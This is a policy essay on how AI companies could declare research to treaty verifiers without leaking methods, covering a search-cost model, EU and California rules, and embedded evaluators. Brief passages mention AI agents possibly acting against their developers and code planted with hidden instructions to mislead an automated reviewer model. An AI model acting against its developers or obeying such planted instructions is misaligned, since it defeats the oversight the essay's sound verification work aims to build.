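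Even a graph can direct competitors' attention to an area of research. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models without describing how it had trained them. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since around February 2026 than in previous years. A competitor can infer that OpenAI found something important in pretraining, and roughly when its effects appeared. Kaplan, who responded by publishing Anthropic's curve, noted that laboratories rarely share this kind of data.

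### What a hint saves: an invented example

A simple model with invented figures can show when it matters that a declaration narrows a rival's search. A company has found a better training method, and a rival wants one too. The rival knows of 200 research directions, exactly one of which works. It tests them one at a time, in random order, for $2 million each, and stops when it finds the one that works.

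The search cost is what the rival spends to find out which direction works. With N directions, the rival needs (N + 1) / 2 tests on average. For 200 directions, this is 100.5 tests, or $201 million at $2 million per test. If a declaration reveals that the answer lies in an area with 20 directions, the expected cost falls to $21 million. If the declaration names the idea, the rival needs only one test to confirm it, at a cost of $2 million.

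The implementation cost is what the rival must then spend to make the idea work. The table compares a simple algorithm that costs $10 million to implement with a project more like a hardware programme, which costs $1 billion.

| What the rival knows | Expected search cost | Total for the simple algorithm | Total for the hardware-like programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the list of 200 directions | $201 million | $211 million | $1,201 million |
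| The right area, with 20 directions | $21 million | $31 million | $1,021 million |
| The idea itself | $2 million | $12 million | $1,002 million |

Learning the area saves the rival $180 million in both cases, which is 15 per cent of the total for the hardware-like programme but 85 per cent for the simple algorithm. The same sentence in a declaration can therefore be a minor leak in one field and a very serious one in another.

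Disclosing the narrow area alone would save the rival about nine-tenths of the $199 million that naming the idea would save. An official who removes a method's name from an entry but leaves in its narrow area has therefore protected fairly little. Giving a broader area would protect more. An entry that narrowed the field only from 200 directions to 100 would save the rival $100 million.

In the model, the rival has no idea where to look, which is rarely true of a serious competitor. If it already thinks there is an even chance that the answer lies in those 20 directions, and tests them before the other 180, it will need 60.5 tests on average, at a cost of $121 million. The declaration then saves it $100 million, which is 76 per cent of its total cost for the simple algorithm and 9 per cent for the hardware-like programme. If the rival was already certain of the area, as DeepSeek may nearly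 have been by September 2024, the declaration saves it nothing, although learning the name of the idea would still save it $19 million.

The model also assumes that the declared area contains the answer. But companies declare research while it is under way, and much research fails. If a rival believes there is only an even chance that the declared area holds the answer, its expected search cost falls by $80 million, from $201 million to $121 million. That is less than half the saving from a reliable hint. The rival's uncertainty protects the company less over time, because a company that expands a project or keeps it going for years reveals that it still believes in it.

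The price of each test matters just as much. If an idea shows its value only in a large model, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, a rival may have to pay $20 million per test instead of $2 million. Learning which area the idea is in would then save the rival $1.8 billion, which is 60 per cent of its total cost even if implementation costs $1 billion. An expensive technology is therefore not automatically safe to describe, because the share saved depends on how the cost of searching compares with the cost of implementing.

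Finally, the model measures cost in money, but a rival may care more about time. If the rival has five teams and each test takes a week, searching 200 directions will take about 20 weeks on average, while searching 20 will take only two and a half. In a field where a competitor's lead may last only four months, saving about 18 weeks could erase the whole lead.

The model leaves out that several directions may work, that tests may mislead, that a rival learns from its failures, and that the rival might never have searched at all without the hint. It does show that, before deciding how coarse an entry should be, an official would need to know how many alternatives a competent rival is considering, what it costs to test them, and how hard the successful one is to implement.

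### Whether AI is lowering the cost of implementation

AI models now write much of the code in AI research, which should make a known idea easier to implement. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

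METR's assessment is a more direct measure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR as finding that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase. If nostalgebraist is right about reinforcement learning, AI's help explained less of it.

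Faster coding speeds up implementation as a whole by a smaller factor, because running experiments still takes chips and time. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. For example, if engineers used to spend half their time on coding and half on other work they can't speed up, even instant coding would at most double what they finish.

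In the invented example, suppose AI cuts the cost of the hardware-like programme from $1 billion to $100 million, while a test still costs $2 million. The $180 million that the declaration saves the rival then rises from 15 per cent of the rival's total cost to 60 per cent. If AI also cuts the cost of a test to $200,000, the saving falls to $18 million and the share stays at 15 per cent. Secrecy becomes more important if AI speeds up implementation more than searching, but less important if AI makes searching very cheap, because rivals will soon find the idea anyway.

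Some evidence suggests that searching for ideas is getting easier too. Patel and Han report that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt said many past improvements in data look like ones that automated researchers could have found simply by trying options and measuring the results. A rival might find ideas like these without a hint. Automation helps less with ideas whose benefits appear only in very large models, because an automated researcher has to run the same expensive test as a human.

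Compute may therefore be the implementation requirement that lasts longest, and it is also the one a verifier could hope to monitor. According to the pseudonymous poster backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a proposal known as Plan A would have made algorithmic progress public because inspectors would be watching every computer cluster large enough to use it. backslashN worries that Anthropic's figure of 10^26 operations undermines the plan, because unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, or may already be. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covered only most of the year's Claude models, and that the most capable ones may well have needed more operations.

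## Drafting an AI research declaration

Proposals for verifying AI agreements cover the declaration of chips in much more detail than the declaration of research, mainly because inspectors can count chips. Several would still give a verifier some account of what laboratories are working on. These are a starting point for a form like Ruritania's, although the sample entries later in this section are invented.

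### What researchers have proposed

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. One of the three she discusses in detail is the voluntary reporting scheme, through which states share information they have no duty to declare, including on research programmes. In her AI version, developers would publish summaries of their compute use, safety test results and news of outside audits, but her examples do not include research programmes. She rates the scheme's feasibility as medium because it depends on companies' willingness. She rates the feasibility of a compulsory list of the hardware in each data centre as low because no international body has the power to demand one. A compulsory research declaration would face the same obstacle.

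The most complete draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Better algorithms would make these limits less effective, so Article VIII also restricts research. A technical body would decide which restricted research to prohibit and which to allow as "controlled" research. Governments would monitor controlled research and make it available to that body for review. Article IX adds interviews with researchers, monitoring of their employment, and auditors inside high-risk organisations.

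The draft is far more precise about chips than about research. Within 120 days, each government must submit a register of its larger chip clusters, giving the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they are connected and, where available, their serial numbers. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. The requirement to make controlled research "available" could mean anything from a one-line summary to the complete code. In the Additional Protocol, the word "general" lets a state comply without revealing a design, but the draft has no equivalent. The protection of a company's secrets would depend mostly on how the reviewers behaved, although under Article IX they must keep as much sensitive information as possible out of their reports to the treaty's governing council.

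*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a restriction on research. Scher, who co-wrote the draft, expects an agreement to require high-risk organisations to declare themselves, and suggests that they could also register their research plans in advance. Registration would mainly stop people from breaking the rules by accident, and would make it harder for others to claim ignorance. If a banned project were found, either the verifier had misclassified it or someone had avoided registering it, which would itself be a flagrant violation. The Agency has the same advantage when it finds an undeclared laboratory.

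Scher also proposes that these organisations keep records and hand over selected ones on request. The records might include meeting notes, code changes and logs of computer use. This resembles the Agency's right to ask for clarification but goes much further. AI inspectors would need the computer files, whereas nuclear inspectors can manage without files or notebooks because uranium leaves traces.

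Other proposals avoid describing research altogether. Scher and Thiergart cover three goals: finding chips, ruling out large training runs and confirming that tests of a model are genuine. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, draws on a database of 33 arms control treaties to design an AI inspectorate. It would continuously monitor indicators such as electricity use and chip exports, and send inspectors when something looked odd. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) is hopeful that research done now could reduce both the cost of verification and the security worries it causes.

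*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) is the proposal closest to a working form. Each AI company would log everything its chips do and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. In the paper's example, 64 per cent of the company's compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 19 per cent to serving customers, and 4 per cent to other research. An outside auditor would check the figures. The company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects, chosen at random and weighted by compute, from only the research it says does *not* improve capabilities.

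A declaration can get around the secrecy problem by describing safety projects and giving only the size of capabilities projects. A company that wants to evade a limit on capabilities research will be tempted to label some of it as safety work, so the supposedly harmless projects need describing. The capabilities projects already count towards the limit, so outsiders need to know only their size. Rivals therefore get descriptions only of the research they probably care about least.

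### Carrying over the seven elements

The IAEA's guidelines list seven things to include in the description of a nuclear project. Most of them also apply to AI, but the central one does not.

| Nuclear element | AI version |
|---|---|
| Title | Keep it, but make it neutral, since a descriptive title may contain the idea |
| Project number | Keep it, and attach the same number to the project's computing logs |
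| Link to the state | Replace it with the company responsible, its funders and the owner of the computers |
| Brief account of the work | Replace it with a broad area and measures of effort |
| Objectives and progress | State the ability the project aims for, and replace progress with a stage |
| Intended application | Keep it, mainly to show whether the result will help to automate AI research |
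| Foreign partners | Keep it, and add cloud providers and contractors |

The project number becomes more useful in AI because a company could also tag its computing jobs with it. An auditor could then add up the jobs for each project and compare the total with the declaration. Dean and Larsen's log would already record the owner, time, chip type, code and data for each research job, so the tag would add one more field.

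Companies do most of the leading AI research, so an AI agreement that required governments only to make "every reasonable effort" to report private work, as the Additional Protocol does, could miss much of the research it was written to cover. Governments would need laws that oblige companies to report.

An AI research declaration has to omit the brief account of the work. Ruritania could safely mention "a molecular laser method", but an equivalent AI entry from early 2024, "rewarding a model for correct answers to mathematics problems", would have come close to disclosing how DeepSeek's R1 was trained.

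Leaving the technique out of a declaration makes it harder to verify, because the Agency was able to question Ruritania's import thanks to the word "molecular". An AI verifier who gets no technical words needs something else that can be checked against other evidence, such as a measure of effort.

### Measuring effort

A company could declare the size of a project's staff, the compute it used, its largest single experiment, its stage, the intended use of the result and how much of the work AI systems did. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several similar measures for whole companies, including the number of researchers, how compute is divided between activities, and the share of research spending that goes to compute. It recommends that governments set up confidential reporting systems for some of these measures, possibly publishing only industry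 totals.

Each measure can mislead on its own. A team of three may now direct thousands of AI agents, so a small staff no longer necessarily means a small project. If the entry also shows that the team's compute has risen tenfold, the verifier can ask whether AI agents are doing the work. Chan and colleagues also consider their measures most useful in combination.

Exact figures would reveal more to rivals than the verifier needs, so it is better to declare compute in bands, each ten times as wide as the last. The bands should allow for the industry's growth. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). If a developer's compute grew at this rate, a project with a constant share of it would move up a band about every 20 months.

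The declaration should have a separate field for the largest experiment, because total compute doesn't reveal its size. A thousand small tests and one big training run may use the same compute, but the big run suggests that the company is trying an idea at scale. Listing every experiment would be pointless, since many can be very small. In the research behind the speech model Moshi, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) found that 42 per cent of runs took less than one chip-day each and together used a negligible share of the compute.

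Companies could also declare results instead of effort. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each laboratory adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss. A laboratory would not cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. A company could declare a loss figure without describing its research. But, as Kaplan points out, the figure does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, so it would not reflect any project that improves that stage.

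### Three entries for one project

Suppose that Pointsmore Models, an invented company in Ruritania, has such a project. Nobody can automatically check whether a legal strategy or a business plan is good, as DeepSeek could with R1's answers in mathematics. The company is looking for a way to train models on tasks of this kind. It could declare the project in its shortest form:

> **Organisation:** Pointsmore Models, 14 Station Road, Pointsmore. **Description:** AI training research.

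A fuller entry gives the purpose, scale and stage:

> **Project:** PM-27-04. **Organisation:** Pointsmore Models, 14 Station Road, Pointsmore. **Computers:** Declared data centres R-3 (Ruritania) and U-1 (Uratopia). **Purpose:** Better performance on tasks that cannot be graded automatically. **Use:** General-purpose models, including the company's own research assistants. **Stage:** Medium-scale tests, begun in January 2027; decision on large-scale use expected by December. **Staff:** 10 to 30. **Compute this quarter:** 10^24 to 10^25 operations. **Largest experiment:** 10^23 to 10^24 operations. **Work that AI did with only high-level supervision:** 25 to 50 per cent.

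The most revealing version repeats all of this and adds the method, which is also invented and may not work:

> **Method:** A second model reads each answer and then takes a test on the same subject. The better it scores, the higher the reward for the answer.

A rival reading the shortest entry learns only that Pointsmore Models does research on training, which it could probably learn from the company's job advertisements anyway. The verifier can use the entry to find the office but can't do much else with it, because almost nothing it might discover would contradict "AI training research". The nuclear entry that mentioned only "advanced laser applications" has the same defect.

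A rival would learn more from the middle entry. The stated purpose is probably the least valuable part, since any company that had read about R1 would want to extend the approach to tasks without checkable answers. From the scale and stage, a rival can learn that the company has put serious resources into the problem, that early tests did not end the project, and that the company will decide by December whether to go further. A rival with a similar project might well increase its budget after reading this.

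The verifier can check much of the middle entry. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type of AI chip, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, the declared compute corresponds to roughly 130 to 1,300 such chips running all quarter. If the logs at the two data centres showed 5,000 chips working on PM-27-04, the verifier could ask why without knowing the method. It could also ask how far the company's research assistants already depend on the project, or why AI's share of the work had doubled since the last report.

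Two sentences are enough to describe the method, and a competent team could start testing it the same day. In the search-cost model, a rival who reads them has almost no search left to do. The verifier gains very little, because it could compare the sentences with the code but could not use them to check the compute, the staff or the stage.

The people who read the entry are also a risk, because an AI inspector who knew several companies' methods would be a very attractive hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

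### Objections to the middle entry

Every laboratory could declare the same purpose for its research, but this would do little harm. If five companies all declare that they want better performance on tasks without automatic grading, none of them has revealed much, and the verifier can still tell them apart by their numbers. The greater danger is that a company will combine its whole research programme into one entry, which would be accurate but useless. An agreement would therefore need to define a project, for example by requiring a separate entry for any line of work that uses more than 1 per cent of a company's research compute.

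The address is a weaker clue than in nuclear research. At 14 Station Road, an inspector would find desks, and perhaps not many people, since some of the team may work from home. The experiments run in data centres that may be in another country and belong to another firm, so the middle entry lists the computers separately. A cloud provider's records are also a second source that the company does not control, and there was no equivalent for Ruritania's laser laboratory. But the list's reliability depends on how well the verifier knows where the chips are, because an entry that leaves out a data centre looks the same as a complete one. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that the obvious way to evade almost any limit on AI research is to do the forbidden work on computers that nobody is effectively monitoring.

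Small experiments are even harder to deal with. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, and concluded that half would still have been possible if everyone had been limited to eight H100 chips. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable". Sampling doesn't help much. If an auditor draws 30 projects at random, with probability proportional to their compute, a project that uses 5 per cent of the total has a 79 per cent chance of being drawn, but one that uses 0.1 per cent has only a 3 per cent chance.

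An idea from a small cluster usually has to move to a large one before it matters, which gives inspectors a chance to find it. Scher suggests having inspectors, or software working for them, review the training code on monitored clusters for methods that nobody had disclosed. A new method with no declared project behind it would be evidence of hidden research. He also relies on whistleblowers, and *Article X* of the online version of MIRI's treaty would protect people who report falsified declarations. None of this would catch a small team that also had a large secret data centre. Research entries would work mainly for known companies that want to obey the law, or at least don't want their staff to catch them breaking it.

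The next objection is that a jump in declared effort signals success. Better formats reduce this problem but don't remove it. With tenfold bands, most changes from one quarter to the next would not show, and a rise of one band might reflect only the company's general growth. But a rise of two bands within a year means that the project has grown more than tenfold. Fourfold growth in the company's compute cannot explain that, so a rival would conclude that something had worked.

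Wider bands would hide this from both the rival and the verifier. A verifier would want to ask about a sudden expansion, so no wording can make the entry useful to the verifier without also informing the rival. The company has to rely on the verifier to keep the entry confidential, at least while the information is valuable.

The nuclear timetable allows a delay of up to sixteen and a half months, about four times as long as OpenAI's lead with o1. An AI declaration on that timetable would often reach the verifier after the secret had lost much of its value. That would suit the companies, but the verifier's information would be out of date.

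The share of research that AI does can change a lot before a declaration is due. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls for companies to report standard measures of AI research to governments and auditors. According to Anthropic's figures, given on GovAI's web page of the same title, AI systems in August 2026 completed 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Under the nuclear rules, a declaration of the August figure would have been due in May 2027.

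Quarterly reports, due a month after each quarter ends, would cut the longest delay to four months and the average to about two and a half. Different fields in the declaration could also have different deadlines. A company might report its total compute every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen suggest, but wait six months before stating a project's purpose. The verifier would see early that compute had grown, and could ask about it if the growth came close to a limit. This works only if the rule can accommodate a six-month delay in learning the purpose.

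### The entry depends on the rule

How much a declaration must contain depends on what the verifier has to decide. The verifier would use the middle entry differently under a limit on research compute, a duty to report automated research, or a ban on a particular method.

A compute limit requires the least description of each project. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts the share of its compute going to capabilities work from 66 per cent to 20 per cent. To check this, an auditor needs the company's total compute and a reliable way to divide it into categories. Once Pointsmore Models has counted PM-27-04 as capabilities research, the project's purpose hardly matters. The shortest entry would be enough if it also gave the project's compute and the company's logs supported the figure.

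Existing public figures on compute are too crude to show whether an AI company would meet a limit on research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73 per cent or more combines research with free users and the company's internal use. Declaring these categories separately would solve the problem without revealing any research methods.

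Most arguments would be about where to draw the line between capabilities research and other work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects, and would rather count too much as capabilities research than too little. They treat work that uses little compute as negligible. This is sensible for a compute limit, since a project on eight chips barely affects the total, even if it produces an important idea. Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat their basic scheme, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

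The most important field in a mandatory declaration of automated AI research is the share of the work that AI does. The verifier also needs to know how people supervise that work and what they use the results for. Again, the developer doesn't need to disclose the method. Anthropic already publishes some of this information voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

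The difficulty here is mostly one of definition. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A document dated the previous day had said that the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although this was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

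Neither statement contains anything a competitor could copy, but a verifier who read both would naturally ask what the company expects its next models to do that this one can't. The answer would matter much more if the law attached penalties to it. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the American congressman Ro Khanna was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. Under a law like that, a company would have a strong reason to argue that its "high-level supervision" was really close supervision, and the verifier would need records of who had approved what.

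The middle entry can't show whether a project complies with a ban on one named method. MIRI's draft, for example, would restrict training methods that let developers build superintelligence on computers scattered outside monitored sites. Two projects with the same purpose, staff, compute and stage would have identical entries even if only one used such a method. Small experiments can also no longer be ignored, because a team using eight chips can break this rule as completely as a team using eight thousand.

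A company could instead declare that none of its projects uses any method on the banned list. If every company signs the same statement, rivals learn nothing from it. Scher proposes a similar measure, in which five or more employees from different divisions would each attest that the company is doing no restricted research. He thinks this would be cheap but would not stop a highly competent violator. But it would give each signer a personal reason to find out whether the statement is true before signing.

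The list would also have to be specific enough for companies to know what to avoid, so it would point every reader, including people outside the agreement, towards methods that governments consider powerful. A signed denial, unlike a compute figure, gives an inspector no number to compare with a log, so somebody would have to look at the code.

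## Limiting the detail to trusted reviewers or a sealed record

Anyone who checks a project's code will learn its method, however little the declaration contained. An agreement can still limit how many people see the code and when. A developer could file the detail with an authority that must keep it confidential, or show it to a few reviewers in its own offices. It could also seal the detail so that nobody outside the developer can read it unless there is a dispute. AI companies already do the first two, though not to support a research declaration. Nuclear researchers have proposed the third for North Korea.

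### Filing the detail with a regulator

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to keep technical documentation on each model and give it on request to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin fining companies for breaches on 2 August 2026.

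The documentation must cover the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise. That would include many algorithmic secrets. The EU's Code of Practice (2025), which companies may sign to show that they comply, includes a form for giving "a general description" of the main steps in training. The Additional Protocol uses the same phrase, but the EU description is much more detailed because it should include methods. A company might naturally write, "We reward the model for correct answers to mathematics problems."

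The EU therefore relies mainly on controlling who reads the form. The AI Office must give a legal basis and a purpose for each request, and may ask only for what it needs. Officials must protect trade secrets and source code, and delete data they no longer need. The level of detail in some fields also depends on the reader. For example, the AI Office can get a model's exact size, while companies that build products on the model get only a range.

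Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" also send the AI Office a report that covers how they developed each model. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 operations. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, and the company can redact it only where national security law requires. If a public summary is needed, the company can leave sensitive commercial information out of it.

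These duties mostly concern finished models. The Act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market, so a company may use a new method for a year before any official can read about it. (It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, but that notice need not describe the method.)

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires less technical detail. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. None of these documents has to explain how a company trains its models. The law also covers only models trained with more than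 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer, so the duties that apply to each model may not cover them.

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The description is itself a coarse declaration, because it tells readers roughly what the developer is hiding. But the full text stays with the developer, so an official has to obtain it to check the description.

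### Reviewers inside the company

Anthropic had shown METR redacted material before any METR staff worked inside the company. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read five passages redacted from the public version and a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

The arrangement that began in October goes further. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". It has therefore started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and letting the team publish its conclusions. Evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. The team's six members use company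 equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto a report, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

METR has already used this freedom to disagree with Anthropic in public. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the company's August risk report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can learn of this disagreement without learning how Anthropic trains its models.

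The outsider also has to trust METR's judgement. In its separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. Another expert might have read it differently, and outsiders cannot check METR's interpretation against the evidence.

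How much a company redacts seems to depend on how close the reviewer's question comes to its methods. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Anthropic redacted heavily when METR asked about the speed of research. A verifier checking research declarations would ask similar questions.

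OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Under OpenAI's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they may see source code, training data, unreleased models and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. Apollo Research gives its own account of the terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce does so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

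| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Company's control over reports | Can require some redactions | Can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions; Transluce may publish no results on internal-only models |
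| What the assessor can publish about redactions | Whether a finding depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Transluce also sends its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An AI agreement could use the same arrangement, with a public conclusion and a full report for a small body that can act on it. Transluce will also publish which access requests OpenAI refused. A list of refusals would also be useful to a verifier, because a refusal can itself point to a problem, as it did when South Korea refused to let inspectors into its laser centre.

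### What employees may tell a reviewer

A reviewer who reads only files depends on the company to choose the right ones, but one who also interviews employees can learn of files that nobody thought to provide. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She complained that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read its internal messages.

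If an employee approaches Apollo without OpenAI's pre-approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. According to NPR, OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

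The confirmation rule helps protect secrets and catch errors, since an engineer may let slip a method or misremember a figure. But it works poorly for finding false declarations, because an engineer who knows that OpenAI has mislabelled a project would have to reveal their doubts to the company before saying much to Apollo. A treaty could keep the company's right to redact methods while letting any employee speak to a reviewer in private.

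Employees would also need to know in advance what they may say. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said that talking to METR was his job.

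The two sides disagree even about whether clear rules existed. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI was developing its policies during that investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. They ask the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Whichever account is right, an engineer who has read both may well decide to tell the next evaluator as little as possible. An agreement could prevent some of this by listing the subjects that staff may discuss with a reviewer and protecting anyone who keeps to the list.

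### What a reviewer remembers

Companies can stop a visitor from copying files. OpenAI, for example, gives Transluce's staff devices to use on site. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, so a reviewer who leaves without a laptop or a phone can't take it with them. But the two sentences that describe Pointsmore Models' invented training method take up less than 200 bytes, and a reviewer would remember them after leaving.

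Even an honest reviewer who keeps her promise not to repeat a method can't stop her knowledge of it from affecting her judgement. Suppose she later advises another company, and someone there proposes an approach she knows failed at the company she reviewed. Objecting would pass on a secret, but staying silent would let her client waste money, and even an uneasy silence may be a hint.

METR (2026) has published its own precautions, which sort information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also keeps a log of slips and near-misses, and warns staff about less obvious ones. For instance, saying that METR does not have access to one company's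 model can help a listener work out whose model it does have. Betting on a public prediction market can also reveal information.

These measures reduce accidental leaks and the number of people who know each secret. They can't do much about a person who decides to talk or who changes jobs. Negotiators might try three further measures.

A state could refuse reviewers from a rival country, as it can refuse IAEA inspectors. This would make it harder for the rival's government to recruit a reviewer as an informant, but it would not protect companies from competitors in their own country. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are both based in San Francisco. And if only American citizens could review American laboratories, China would have little reason to trust their conclusions. Both sides might accept reviewers from third countries, but some of those countries have AI companies of their own.

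**Employment limits.** OpenAI's protocols include a cooling-off period for assessors. A one-year ban on joining a competitor would have outlasted the four months between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. But some ideas stay valuable for longer, and a ban on employment doesn't stop assessors from sharing what they know in private conversation. California also voids most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, so a ban there would probably require legislation. The longer a ban lasts, the fewer good engineers will apply for a job that already pays less.

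**Automated reviewers.** An AI model could read the code on a sealed computer at the company, give one of a few fixed answers and then be erased, so it couldn't take what it had read to a later job or repeat it in conversation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe the kind of equipment this would need: small computer clusters that both sides can physically secure, and devices that both have vetted, which check what AI chips are doing without disclosing models, data or code. Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. They expect that cheats could get round the technical methods until research makes substantial progress, but that interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin with relatively little preparation.

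Even a sealed reviewer can leak information through its answers. Each yes-or-no answer can at most halve a list of possibilities, but eight answers can distinguish 2^8, or 256, cases, enough to identify the one successful direction among the 200 in the earlier search-cost example. An agreement would therefore have to limit both the number of questions and the length of the answers. "Does this project use a method on the banned list?" is fairly safe, because the expected answer is "no" and rules out very little, but "Does it involve a second model?" is much riskier.

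An automated reviewer can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. The company might hide instructions in its code to mislead the reviewer, or show the reviewer code that differs from what its chips are running. The two sides would have to agree on whose model does the reviewing, and each might suspect that the model has a hidden fault. Baker and colleagues also limit their proposals to the use of thousands of chips for several months, so the proposals would not cover an important experiment on eight chips.

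### Sealing the description

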